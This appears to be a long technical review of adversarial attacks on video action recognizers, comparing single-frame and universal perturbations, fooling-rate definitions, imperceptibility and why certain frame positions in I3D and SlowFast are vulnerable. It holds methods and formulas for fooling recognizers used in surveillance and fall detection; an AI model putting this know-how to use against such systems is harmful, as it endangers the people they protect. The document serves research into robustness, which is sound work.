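# Single-frame and universal adversarial perturbations against video action recognition: fooling rates and imperceptibility

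## How action recognizers read video and what it means to fool them

An action recognizer is a program that takes in a short video clip and names what people are doing in it by picking one label from a fixed list, such as "mowing lawn" or "playing violin". Modern recognizers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on many labelled videos. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) lists surveillance, fall detection in elderly care and self-driving cars among the uses for action recognizers.

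Adding an adversarial perturbation, a carefully computed pattern of small pixel changes, can make these networks mislabel footage that looks ordinary to a person. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reported that changing a single frame was often enough. The practical worry is that nobody notices the wrong label. To demonstrate this risk, an experiment must show that the same perturbation both fools the network and is invisible, rather than using a strong perturbation for the first and a weak one for the second.

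### From video to clip

A video is a sequence of still frames, commonly 25 or 30 per second, so each frame stays on screen for 40 or about 33 milliseconds. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but most recognizers accept far fewer at once. Their input is a clip, a fixed number of frames, often 16 or 32.

A clip may skip frames of the video. C3D, the recognizer that Li and colleagues attacked, takes 16 consecutive frames. But Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, took 64 consecutive frames and dropped every other one, leaving a 32-frame clip that spans about two seconds. The network never receives the dropped frames, so perturbing one would have no effect. When Hwang and colleagues describe attacking one frame, they mean one that the recognizer receives.

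A clip covers only part of a video, so the usual test procedure combines predictions from several. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) took ten clips spread evenly over each video, cropped each in three places, and averaged the 30 predictions. Averaging weakens the effect of changing a single frame. In a 300-frame video, ten evenly spaced 64-frame clips start about 26 frames apart, so changing one frame alters at most three of them. Hwang and colleagues define their attack on a single clip, and a fooling rate for single clips may not hold for a system that averages across a whole video.

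Live footage has no fixed end, so a recognizer cannot average its scores over the whole video. Li and colleagues describe the common solution, a sliding window. The recognizer scores a clip, moves along the stream by a fixed step and scores the next one. The system then smooths each action's scores over time and uses the resulting curves to decide which actions to report. An attacker who watches the same stream does not know at which frame each window begins, and a perturbation designed for one alignment may fail at another.

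### How the networks handle time

*Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014) combined two networks. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type for still images, turns each frame into a list of numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes these lists in order and carries a memory from frame to frame, with learned gates that control how much of the memory it keeps. The CNN+LSTM model produces label probabilities at every frame and averages them. The memory can carry a disturbance in an early frame into later ones, and the attack in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) exploits this.

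Most later models treat time as a third dimension of the picture. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3D convolution slides a block of weights across width, height and time, so each sum combines neighbouring frames. C3D uses 3×3×3 blocks. I3D, short for inflated 3D network, starts from a network already trained on images. Inflating it means copying each flat grid several times along the time axis and dividing the weights by the number of copies, so a video that repeats one image initially gives the same output as the image itself.

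Networks also condense time. The temporal stride is the number of positions the block moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the number of time steps. Pooling replaces a small neighbourhood of values with one value, typically the largest, and can also have a stride. In the I3D model that Hwang and colleagues tested, the first convolution and the first pooling layer both have a temporal stride of 2, so 32 frames become 16 time steps and then eight. Some frames contribute more than others to those eight steps, which the researchers give as the reason some frame positions are far more vulnerable.

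SlowFast runs two 3D networks in parallel on the same video clip, which is 64 frames long in the example that Feichtenhofer and colleagues specify. The Slow pathway takes one frame in 16, four in all, and captures appearance. The Fast pathway takes every second frame, 32 in all, and captures motion. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels (the parallel maps of features that a network computes) as the Slow pathway and uses about a fifth of the total computation. Links pass information from Fast to Slow along the way. Of the 64 frames, four enter both pathways, 28 enter only the Fast one, and 32 enter neither.

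Channel-separated networks save computation in another way. An ordinary 3D convolution mixes nearby points and channels in a single operation. *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Wang and colleagues, 2019) splits this operation between a 1×1×1 layer, which mixes channels at one point in space and time, and a 3×3×3 layer, which mixes neighbouring points within each channel. The "interaction-reduced" version, ir-CSN, omits one of the channel-mixing layers in each block. For attacks, the network's early layers matter more than the savings in computation. The first convolution and the first pooling layer have a temporal stride of 1, so the network treats all input frames alike at the start and reduces temporal resolution only in later stages.

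Each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions. Wang and colleagues added blocks that compute the output at each position as a weighted average of the features at all positions in the clip, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. Self-attention is one form of this operation, and it lets a single layer connect the first frame with the last. Video transformers consist mainly of self-attention layers, usually applied to small patches of the frames. A change in one frame can therefore affect every other part of the clip within one layer, but this alone does not make a transformer easier or harder to fool.

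### Two datasets

Most of the attacks start from one of two public collections. One is UCF101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) assembled from YouTube. It has 13,320 short videos in 101 classes, all at 25 frames per second and 320×240 pixels, with a mean length of 7.21 seconds. Many of the videos come from the same original recording and share a background or an actor. Unless the test excludes other videos from the same recordings, a perturbation will be tested on near-copies of the videos it was computed on.

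Kinetics-400 avoids the problem by taking each video from a different YouTube source. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, counted 306,245 videos of about ten seconds in 400 classes, an average of 766 per class. By October 2020, the average had fallen to 683 and the smallest class had 303 videos, below the original minimum of 400 (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020, *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*), so two studies on Kinetics-400 may not have used quite the same videos.

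Each Kinetics video has one label, even if it shows several actions. Kay and colleagues give the example of someone texting while driving a car, and therefore recommend checking whether the correct label is among the model's top five predictions. Attack studies generally check only the top prediction, so a perturbation that changes the output for this video from "driving a car" to "texting" counts as a success even though the new label is also true.

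### Computing a perturbation

Each pixel has a value from 0 to 255 in each colour channel. The usual limit on a perturbation is ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any of these values. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

Within that limit the attacker wants the changes that hurt the recognizer most. A standard method comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and goes by the name of iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. In the form that Hwang and colleagues applied to a single frame, each step is

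$$X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\left(X_n + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(X_n, y)\big)\right)$$

Here X₀ is the original frame, Xₙ the frame after n steps, N the total number of steps and y the correct label. J is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to y. The gradient ∇J shows how raising each pixel value would change the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change, plus or minus. Clipping keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of its original value.

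With ε = 8 and N = 30, each step moves a pixel by 8/30, or about 0.27 of a grey level. If a pixel starts at 120 and the gradient is positive all 30 times, its value rises to 128. If the gradient is positive 20 times and negative ten times, the value ends near 122.67. A pixel that starts at 252 and always moves up reaches the maximum of 255 at the twelfth step, for a total change of 3. Thirty steps of 8/30 cannot add up to more than 8, so this version doesn't need clipping to keep the change within ε. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by a full grey level per step and took ten steps for ε = 8, so a pixel that always moved in the same direction would have changed by 10 if clipping had not limited the change to 8.

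The method is a white-box attack because it needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients and often relies on transferability, meaning that a perturbation computed for one model frequently works on another. In a small demonstration by Kurakin and colleagues, a phone app misclassified printed images made without access to its model. Both terms describe only what the attacker knows. Attacking a video stream also requires a way to alter it, and Li and colleagues assume an intruder on the connection or malware on the device.

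ε says little about how a perturbation looks. It caps the change to a single value and ignores how many pixels and how many frames change. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less because, in their judgement, people perceive such changes as slight noise if they perceive them at all. They were judging still images, and a frame that flashes by for 33 milliseconds is a different viewing situation.

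### Counting successes

The fooling rate is the share of tested clips that the recognizer mislabels after perturbation. This definition doesn't specify which clips to test, and that choice can change the rate considerably because recognizers mislabel many clips even without an attack. Feichtenhofer and colleagues report that the 8×8 version of SlowFast classifies 77.0% of Kinetics-400 videos correctly, so it gets 23% wrong before any attack.

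Suppose a test has 1,000 clips, and the recognizer labels 770 correctly and 230 wrongly. The perturbation turns 616 of the correct labels into wrong ones. Of the 230 clips that were already wrong, 130 keep the same wrong label, 90 switch to another wrong label and ten become correct.

| What the study counts | Calculation | Fooling rate | Rate for a perturbation that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
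| Wrong labels, among clips that were right before | 616 / 770 | 80.0% | 0% |
| Wrong labels, among all clips | (616 + 130 + 90) / 1,000 | 83.6% | 23.0% |
| Changed labels, among all clips | (616 + 90 + 10) / 1,000 | 71.6% | 0% |

The same attack thus scores between 72% and 84%. As the last column shows, if mistakes the recognizer already makes without an attack count, an attacker who does nothing still "fools" it 23% of the time. The distortion is largest for weak attacks and nearly disappears as the fooling rate approaches 100%.

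Published studies do not all calculate fooling rates the same way. Wei and colleagues report the percentage of perturbed videos that the network misclassifies. Hwang and colleagues write their formulas for a clip that the model labels correctly, but they describe their test set only as 4,000 Kinetics videos, ten drawn at random from each class, and don't mention removing those the model already got wrong. If those videos were kept, they would hardly affect the highest rates, but the low rates, for weak perturbations or less vulnerable frames, could include a sizeable share of errors the model makes without any perturbation.

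The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. I-FGSM can be adapted for this by making each step lower the loss for the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label that the network considered least likely, because untargeted attacks often produce trivial errors, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. Targeted attacks are harder but usually more useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues use "target class" differently, to mean the true action that the attacker wants to hide, whatever label replaces it.

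### One perturbation for every video

I-FGSM as described computes a new perturbation for each clip, so the attacker must already have the clip. A universal perturbation removes that requirement because it is a single pattern, computed once, that the attacker adds to any input.

The idea comes from work on still images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a pattern v, with its size kept under a set limit, such that the network labels x + v differently from x for most images x. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, it finds the smallest addition that would change the label, adds this to the pattern and shrinks the result back under the limit. After several passes, the pattern changes the label of most images in the set.

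"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed patterns from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others. With no pixel value changed by more than 10, the patterns changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the test images across six networks. These figures count any change of label, as in the bottom row of the table above. Separate test images were necessary because a high rate on the images used to compute a pattern would not show that it is universal.

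Wei and colleagues average the loss over many videos instead of using the loss for one, and Hwang and colleagues average the gradient in the same way. The attacker can then do the slow computation beforehand, because there would be no time for it during a live stream.

### What "unnoticed" can mean

Papers describe perturbations as imperceptible, inconspicuous, stealthy or hard to detect, often using these terms interchangeably. The terms cover three separate claims: that people cannot see the change, that people see it but suspect nothing, and that software cannot detect it.

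Whether a perturbation is invisible depends on what people can see under given viewing conditions. Researchers can test this by showing people the original and perturbed versions and asking whether they notice a difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the word "quasi-imperceptible" on weaker evidence than that. They rely on example images and the small size of the perturbation relative to the image.

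A viewer may notice a perturbation without suspecting an attack, since a grainy flash could come from compression or a cheap camera. To test this, researchers would need viewers who have no original for comparison and don't know that an attack is possible. The system's output can also arouse suspicion. Li and colleagues point out that a perturbation that spoils every label in a stream may reveal the attack, because the system would suddenly report many people performing rare actions. A very high fooling rate across all actions is therefore a drawback for the attacker, and they designed their perturbation to disrupt recognition of one action and leave the others unaffected. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that their universal patterns pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, and an operator might well notice the same odd label recurring.

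Unlike a human viewer, software can examine every frame for as long as necessary and compare it with its neighbours, so a display time of 33 milliseconds does not make a perturbation harder for it to detect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that small perturbations are relatively difficult to detect because they barely affect the statistics of the data. This is a reason to expect detectors to miss them, but only a test against an actual detector can show how often that happens. Wei and colleagues infer from the small number of frames they change that their perturbations are both imperceptible and difficult to detect. Hwang and colleagues want the perturbation to be invisible in order to conceal that an attack took place, which makes sense where the only observers are human.

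## Experiments that change one frame of each video

Wei and colleagues arrived at single-frame attacks from the other end, with a perturbation that could touch every frame. The models they attacked combine a CNN with a recurrent network such as an LSTM. They searched for the perturbation E that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert E_t \rVert_2 \; - \; J(X+E,\,y)$$

X is the video, T its number of frames, y its correct label and J the loss, as in I-FGSM. Eₜ is the part of the perturbation in frame t, and ‖Eₜ‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The L2,1 norm is the sum of these lengths over all frames. The constant λ sets the weight of the perturbation's size relative to the loss.

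This sum is smaller when a perturbation of a given overall size is concentrated in few frames. For example, a perturbation with length 3 in one frame and 4 in another has an ordinary length (the L2 norm) of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², but its L2,1 norm is 7. For a perturbation of length 5 in a single frame, both norms are 5. The L2,1 penalty also helps remove small perturbations left in other frames. Shrinking a frame's perturbation from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the L2,1 norm by 0.1, as much as shrinking another's from 4.0 to 3.9. If another frame already had length 4, shrinking the small perturbation from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the L2 norm by only about 0.004, so an L2 penalty would do little to remove it.

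The penalty alone doesn't let the attacker decide how many frames to change. Wei and colleagues therefore added a temporal mask, a list with a 1 for each frame that the perturbation may alter and a 0 for each frame that must stay unchanged. They mostly put the 1s at the start of the video.

Because the network has memory, changing early frames can affect how it labels later ones. When Wei and colleagues altered only the first eight of 40 frames, the network also mislabelled later, unaltered frames. The effect can fade, though. In one of their four examples, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again. Altering frames at random positions also worked in the four examples they show.

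### Fewer frames, larger changes

On test videos from UCF101, Wei and colleagues measured what happens as the mask leaves fewer frames open to change.

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.0698 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

Altering one frame instead of 40 lowers the fooling rate by 40 percentage points and multiplies the mean perturbation by 28. The increase in the altered frame could be much larger, because Wei and colleagues define the measure as the average change per pixel without specifying whether pixels in untouched frames count. If they do, the average change in the single altered frame is 40 times the reported value, or about 77 on a scale of 0 to 255, which would be hard to miss. Wei and colleagues judged that the four altered frames they print look identical to the originals,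 which fits the reported value better than 77, but they did not ask viewers.

Wei and colleagues compared the attack on four models, with the first 20 of the 40 frames altered and the ordinary norm as the penalty. The fooling rate was 100% for an LSTM and for a GRU (a simpler network with gated memory), 95.2% for a recurrent network without gates, and 87.3% for a model that only averages over frames. This order supports their explanation that memory helps the attack. But the 87.3% rate shows that an attack on half the frames hardly needs memory, since 20 altered predictions can outweigh 20 clean ones. Altering only one frame would be a better test of memory's role, because a model without memory would then have 39 clean predictions out of 40.

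### A fixed frame for each model

Hwang and colleagues attacked 3D convolutional networks, which have no memory of this kind. They dropped the penalty, fixed the frame in advance and limited every pixel change to ε. For each model they picked the frame position where a perturbation had worked best, which was the 31st of 32 for I3D, the 29th for SlowFast and the first for ir-CSN. These positions follow from how each network samples and condenses time, so the attacker can find them once and reuse them for every video, but must still compute the pixel changes for each clip.

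Hwang and colleagues used pretrained models from MMAction2, an open-source library for video recognition. They tried 30, 50 and 100 steps of I-FGSM and report the results for 30, which they found sufficient. The last row below shows the results of their rerun of Wei and colleagues' method on the same models.

| Attack | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, ε = 2 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
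| One frame, ε = 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| One frame, ε = 8 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| One frame, ε = 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Wei's method | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the first row, where ε = 2, the attack succeeds on 60% to 83% of clips, although it changes no value in the altered frame by more than two grey levels out of 255 and leaves the other 31 frames unchanged. Raising ε from 8 to 16 barely increases the fooling rates for I3D and SlowFast, which are already close to the maximum. Hwang and colleagues also showed viewers one-frame perturbations at all four values of ε, so their evidence on visibility covers the same range of strengths as their fooling rates.

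These rates probably do not include errors that the models make without an attack. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise of up to 64 grey levels to a single frame, the fooling rate was at most 12%, whatever the frame's position. SlowFast misclassifies 23% of videos without an attack, so its rate could hardly have been that low if those errors had counted.

### An uncertain baseline

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the last row that Wei's method "does not effectively capture the vulnerability" of these models. Their comparison lacks the detail to support that, because they don't report the perturbation size, the number of altered frames or the number of steps for their rerun of Wei's method. The method has no ε and instead balances perturbation size against loss through λ. On I3D it scores 0.81, against 0.83 for the one-frame attack at ε = 2, and either could score higher if the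 perturbations were equally large. On ir-CSN, Wei's method scores higher than the one-frame attack at ε = 2.

The rerun was also added after the 2020 version of the paper by Hwang and colleagues, which has the same fooling rates for the one-frame attack but no comparison with Wei.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Wei's method exploiting the memory of an LSTM. The method's formula needs only gradients, which a 3D network supplies just as well, but altering the first frames and relying on the disturbance to spread does depend on memory. The explanation therefore holds if the rerun altered early frames, but Hwang and colleagues don't specify which frames they altered.

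In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) also reran Wei's method, applying it to the first frame of UCF101 videos. They fooled an I3D model on 10.1% of the videos, while Hwang and colleagues had reported 81%. The I3D rate rose to 40.5% when they allowed 500 steps instead of 100 and set a limit on the L2,1 norm. On a CNN+LSTM model, the type for which Wei and colleagues designed the attack, their rerun gave 52.8%, fairly close to the original 59.7%.

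Such gaps are common in this field. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) say that choices such as clip length, frame sampling and how a system combines clips can affect reported robustness as much as the model does. Their benchmark runs 14 attacks under the same rules, but it includes neither Wei's attack nor the one-frame attack of Hwang and colleagues.

### Searching for the best frame in each video

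Mu and colleagues reran Wei's method as a baseline for their own attack, DeepSAVA. Unlike Wei's method, DeepSAVA distorts the frame as well as adding noise, and it searches each video for the best frame to attack.

The distortion moves every pixel slightly, so the frame bends a little, as if the camera had shaken. Shifting an edge by one pixel greatly changes many pixel values, although the picture looks nearly the same. Mu and colleagues therefore replaced the L2,1 penalty with one based on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and is less sensitive to small shifts.

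DeepSAVA also has to choose which frame to perturb, and it can't use gradients for this because frame numbers are whole numbers. Trying all 40 frames works but is slow, so DeepSAVA uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate, from the results so far, which untried frame is likely to give the greatest improvement. It computes a perturbation for that frame, records the loss and updates the estimate. After a set number of trials, it keeps the frame with the best result. On 100 videos, this search reached the same fooling rates as trying every frame, and took 16.1 seconds per video instead of 70.4.

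The main test used 200 videos of 40 frames each, with one altered frame and at most 100 steps. One of the three models, Inception-v3, is a network for still images that Mu and colleagues applied to video. These are the averages over ten runs on UCF101:

| Attack on one frame | CNN+LSTM | I3D | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei's method, first frame | 52.8% | 10.1% | 42.3% |
| DeepSAVA, first frame | 56.2% | 47.6% | 68.9% |
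| DeepSAVA, best frame found | 57.2% | 99.9% | 70.4% |

For I3D, finding the right frame doubles the fooling rate. This agrees with Hwang and colleagues' finding that the first frame was not among I3D's weak positions. For CNN+LSTM, the search adds one percentage point, and Mu and colleagues report that it mostly picked frames near the start. This would be expected if a disturbance spreads forward through memory, since an early frame has the most frames after it.

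The fooling rate for the same kind of network can vary widely between datasets. DeepSAVA's fooling rate against the CNN+LSTM model was 100% on HMDB51, a collection of about 7,000 videos in 51 classes, but 57.2% on UCF101. These rates appear to exclude videos that the model misclassified before the attack, because a weak rival attack scored 0% on I3D. The later paper *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) again reports rates of 99.5% to 100% for I3D with one frame changed.

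The distortion's contribution is less clear. On the first frame of I3D's input, noise alone fooled the model on 10.1% of videos, distortion alone on 30.0% and both together on 47.6%. Mu and colleagues then searched for the best frame using both together, but their table has no result for noise alone in that frame. Hwang and colleagues reached a 99% fooling rate at ε = 8 with noise alone in a well-chosen frame, which suggests that distortion may be unnecessary if the position is right. This is a guess, because the two studies used different I3D models and datasets.

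Limiting the size of the change makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the attack look weaker. When SSIM had to be at least 0.96 (1 means identical), DeepSAVA fooled I3D on 96.2% of videos with the best frame and 51.9% with the first. At 0.98, the rates fell to 35.4% and 16.6%, so choosing the frame still helped. Mu and colleagues describe the altered frames as a little shaky but not obviously so, based on their own impression rather than a viewer test.

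### Choosing frames without gradients

An attacker without gradients has even more reason to choose frames well, because every trial uses a query to the recognizer. *TenAd* (2025) describes an early method, the heuristic attack, which removes one frame at a time, runs the recognizer on the rest, and ranks the frames by how much each removal mattered. *TenAd* argues that this method judges frames only individually. Two frames that show the same gesture may each seem unnecessary, even though removing both would change the label.

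This objection does not apply when the attacker alters only one frame. But removing a frame tests how much the recognizer relies on it, while the attacker wants to know how much damage a perturbation there would do. DeepSAVA measures that damage directly. *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses attack results to choose frames. A learning program proposes frames, the attack runs on them, and the outcome serves as feedback for the next proposal.

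Later methods also limit which parts of each frame they perturb. The attack in *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) selects key frames and key regions together. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one learning program chooses the frames and another chooses the regions, and a reversing step keeps the perturbation to a minimum. Both methods select a set of frames rather than a single one, so their fooling rates do not measure how often perturbing one frame is enough.

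### What counts as a success

In all the one-frame results above, any wrong label counts as a success. Some of the wrong labels are absurd. Wei and colleagues got a video of a crawling baby classified as "playing basketball", and Hwang and colleagues changed "arranging flowers" to "peeling apples". Others are close to the correct label. In one example from *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, "military parade" becomes "band marching", a mistake that a person might make too.

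A fooling rate of 0.83 doesn't separate near misses from confusions between unrelated actions, and for some uses only the latter matter. A near miss matters little in a video archive that confuses two ball games, but a fall detector that reports "lying down" instead of "falling" has failed. Kinetics-400 has many closely related classes, which makes near misses easier to produce. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether changing one frame can force a label of the attacker's choice, so their rates show only that the attack often replaces the correct label with a wrong one.

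### The exact frames the network receives

These attackers know the network's weights and which frames of the video it receives. MMAction2's versions of I3D and ir-CSN are labelled 32x2x1, which MMAction2's *Tutorial 1* explains as clip length, frame interval and number of clips. The network receives 32 frames, taken from every other frame of the video, so the 31st is 60 frames after the start of the clip. If the clip starts one frame later, the network skips the altered frame, and the fooling rate drops to zero however strong the perturbation is.

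Compression can also weaken these attacks, because they alter decoded frames and videos are usually compressed afterwards for storage or sending. Mu and colleagues found that frames with only added noise may stop fooling the model after compression, while their distortions withstand it better. They give no rates for this in their main results. The faintest perturbations are presumably the most likely to fail, since video compression discards fine detail.

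### One clip or an average over several

Hwang and colleagues report fooling rates for single clips and do not mention averaging. Mu and colleagues also give their models one 40-frame input per video. The published accuracies of such models often come from several clips per video. MMAction2's *Action Recognition Models* lists results for "10 clips x 3 crop", and the library's test command for ir-CSN averages the probabilities over the clips.

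A rough calculation shows how much averaging could protect a video. Suppose the attack is perfect on the clips it reaches, so that the correct label gets probability 0 there and one wrong label gets 1. On the untouched clips, the correct label has probability p and that wrong label q. If the attack reaches k of ten clips, the averaged prediction stays correct as long as

$$(10-k)(p-q) > k$$

If the changed frame reaches one of the ten clips, a lead of 0.12 for the correct label on the other nine is enough to keep the prediction correct. If it reaches three, the lead on the other seven must exceed 0.43. A recognizer that gives the correct label 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1 would be right in both cases, so only videos on which the model was already unsure would change label.

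In a ten-second video, where the clips start about 26 frames apart, one altered frame can also reach at most three clips, and it would rarely do equal damage in all three. If the attacker alters the 31st frame of one clip, that frame is the 18th in a clip that starts 26 frames later and the fifth in one that starts 52 frames later. I3D is not vulnerable at the 18th or the fifth position. If rounding makes the clips start 27 frames apart instead of 26, the later clip skips the altered frame.

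Wei and colleagues' attack succeeded even though their model averages 40 frame-by-frame predictions, because the model's memory carried the disturbance from the first frame into the predictions for the others. Separate clips share no memory, so a clip without the altered frame gives the same output as before. An attacker who expects averaging across clips could alter one frame in every clip, or compute the perturbation against the averaged output. The first option means up to ten altered frames in ten seconds of video, and evidence that viewers miss a single altered frame would not show whether they miss several. Hwang and colleagues report no fooling rate for either option.

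## Frame-by-frame probing of three recognizers

Hwang and colleagues found the positions for their one-frame attack by perturbing each of the 32 frames separately with I-FGSM and recording each position's fooling rate over 4,000 Kinetics clips. A frame may be vulnerable because it shows the decisive gesture, but that gesture comes at different positions in different videos. Averaging over thousands of clips should therefore remove most of the influence of content and leave the influence of the network.

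I3D was still much easier to fool at positions 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31 than anywhere else. SlowFast also had eight vulnerable frames, at positions 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 29. In both networks, the vulnerable frames were four positions apart. The third network, ir-CSN, had no such period, and its fooling rate varied little with position. These patterns held at every ε from 2 to 16. Hwang and colleagues call this structural vulnerability, a weakness that comes from how a network handles time.

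### Random noise as a probe

Hwang and colleagues then replaced I-FGSM with uniform random noise of up to 64 grey levels (±16 in the first version of their paper, from November 2020). The noise rarely fooled the networks, but it identified the same positions. Random noise doesn't use the network's gradients as I-FGSM does, so the I-FGSM results are unlikely to reflect only a quirk of the gradients at certain positions.

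Noise also takes much less computation. Thirty I-FGSM steps at 32 positions on 4,000 clips require 3.84 million gradient computations for each value of ε. With noise, the network classifies each perturbed clip only once, for a total of 128,000 runs. Hwang and colleagues found that 100 randomly chosen clips were enough to find the most vulnerable frames, which reduces the total to 3,200. Anyone who can submit clips and see the labels could do this, so keeping the weights secret does not hide the vulnerable positions. Computing a strong perturbation for those positions still requires white-box access.

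A sample of 100 clips gives only a rough fooling rate for each frame position, though. If noise at one position fools a network on 12% of all clips, it will fool the network on about 12 of the 100, give or take three. That is enough to distinguish this position from one with a rate of 2%, but not from one with a rate of 10%. The sample should therefore be more reliable for finding the group of vulnerable frames than for finding the single worst one.

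### Why every fourth frame matters in I3D

I3D's first convolution combines five consecutive frames and moves two frames per step. MMAction2's code adds two frames of zeros at each end of the clip. If outputs are numbered from j = 0 and the clip's frames from 1, output j covers frames 2j − 1 to 2j + 3. The first output covers the two added frames and frames 1 to 3, and the second covers frames 1 to 5.

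The pooling layer that follows has a temporal stride of 2. In MMAction2's code, it spans only one time step, so it does no pooling along the time axis. It keeps outputs 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14, and drops the rest. The eight remaining windows are

$$\{4m-1,\; 4m,\; 4m+1,\; 4m+2,\; 4m+3\}, \qquad m = 0, 1, \dots, 7$$

This explains why the vulnerable frames are four apart. Explaining why they start at frame 3 also requires the convolution's weights. Hwang and colleagues measured the weights' average size at the five positions in the window as 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the fifth position has about 59% of the total (between 51% and 68%, allowing for rounding). The fifth frame of each window is frame 4m + 3, which gives 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, the eight positions that the probe found.

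Adding up the weights for each frame over all the windows that contain it gives a more detailed prediction:

| Frame position | Place in the remaining windows | Number of windows | Summed average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, … 27 | Fifth in one, first in the next | 2 | 0.11 |
| 31 | Fifth | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2, 6, … 30 | Fourth | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1, 5, … 29 | Third | 1 | 0.02 |
| 4, 8, … 28 | Second | 1 | 0.01 |
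| 32 | None | 0 | 0 |

The 31st frame helps separate the effect of the stride from that of the weights. If all five weights were equal, frames 3 to 27 in the first row would still count double because they belong to two windows. The 31st belongs to only one, so it would be no more vulnerable than the 30th. Hwang and colleagues found it was the most vulnerable frame, which supports their view that the uneven weights matter as well as the stride.

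This unevenness probably arose in training, because inflation gives all five positions the same initial weights. Hwang and colleagues don't explain why training shifted most of the weight to the last frame.

The table also implies that changing the 32nd frame should have no effect, because the pooling layer drops the only window that contains it. Hwang and colleagues do not comment on this frame. If perturbing it ever changed I3D's prediction, either the derivation would be wrong or the tested model would differ from the library's code.

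The period stays at four rather than eight, even though MMAction2's code by default halves the number of time steps once more at a later stage. The earlier layer always drops the same output, but the later one keeps the larger of two neighbouring values, so neither neighbour has a built-in advantage.

The size of the first layer's weights probably doesn't fully explain why some frames are more vulnerable. A pixel change of 16 in the 30th frame, with a weight of 0.03, should affect the first layer about as much as a change of 5 in the 31st, with a weight of 0.10. Since ε = 4 at the 31st frame fools I3D on 95% of clips, ε = 16 should make the 30th almost as vulnerable. But Hwang and colleagues report that the vulnerable frames stand out at every ε. Averaging over all the weights in a layer may hide some that matter more than others, or later layers may widen the gap between frames.

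### The frames that both SlowFast pathways receive

The explanation for SlowFast is simpler. In the 8×8 version that Hwang and colleagues tested, the Fast pathway receives all 32 frames of the clip and the Slow pathway receives every fourth. The vulnerable frames are the eight that enter both pathways (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29).

A perturbation in the second frame enters only the Fast pathway, which has far fewer channels than the Slow pathway, and can influence the Slow pathway only through the connections between them. The Fast pathway is structured like I3D but has a temporal stride of 1, so it adds no periodic pattern of its own.

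Hwang and colleagues emphasise that both pathways use the vulnerable frames. But the Fast pathway uses every frame, so any frame that enters the Slow pathway enters both. The probe therefore cannot show whether a perturbation has to disturb both pathways or only the Slow one. Feeding the perturbed frame to one pathway and the clean frame to the other would settle this, but they report no such test.

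### No safe position in ir-CSN

ir-CSN has no period of four because its first layers, with their temporal stride of 1, treat all frames alike. By the time the network reduces its temporal resolution, its convolutions have mixed each frame with its neighbours. Dropping a time step at that stage probably removes less of what any single frame contributed.

Because ir-CSN treats all frames alike, a defender cannot safely ignore any of them. At ε = 16, the fooling rate ranges from 75.4% at the least vulnerable position to 97% at the most vulnerable, so an attacker who picked a position at random would still fool ir-CSN on at least three clips in four. With small perturbations, however, ir-CSN is the hardest of the three recognizers to fool, even at its most vulnerable position.

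The difference in strides may not be the only reason for ir-CSN's high minimum. ir-CSN also has 152 layers, compared with 50 for I3D and SlowFast, and uses a different type of convolution. Because the networks differ in several ways, it is impossible to tell how much of the high minimum comes from the strides.

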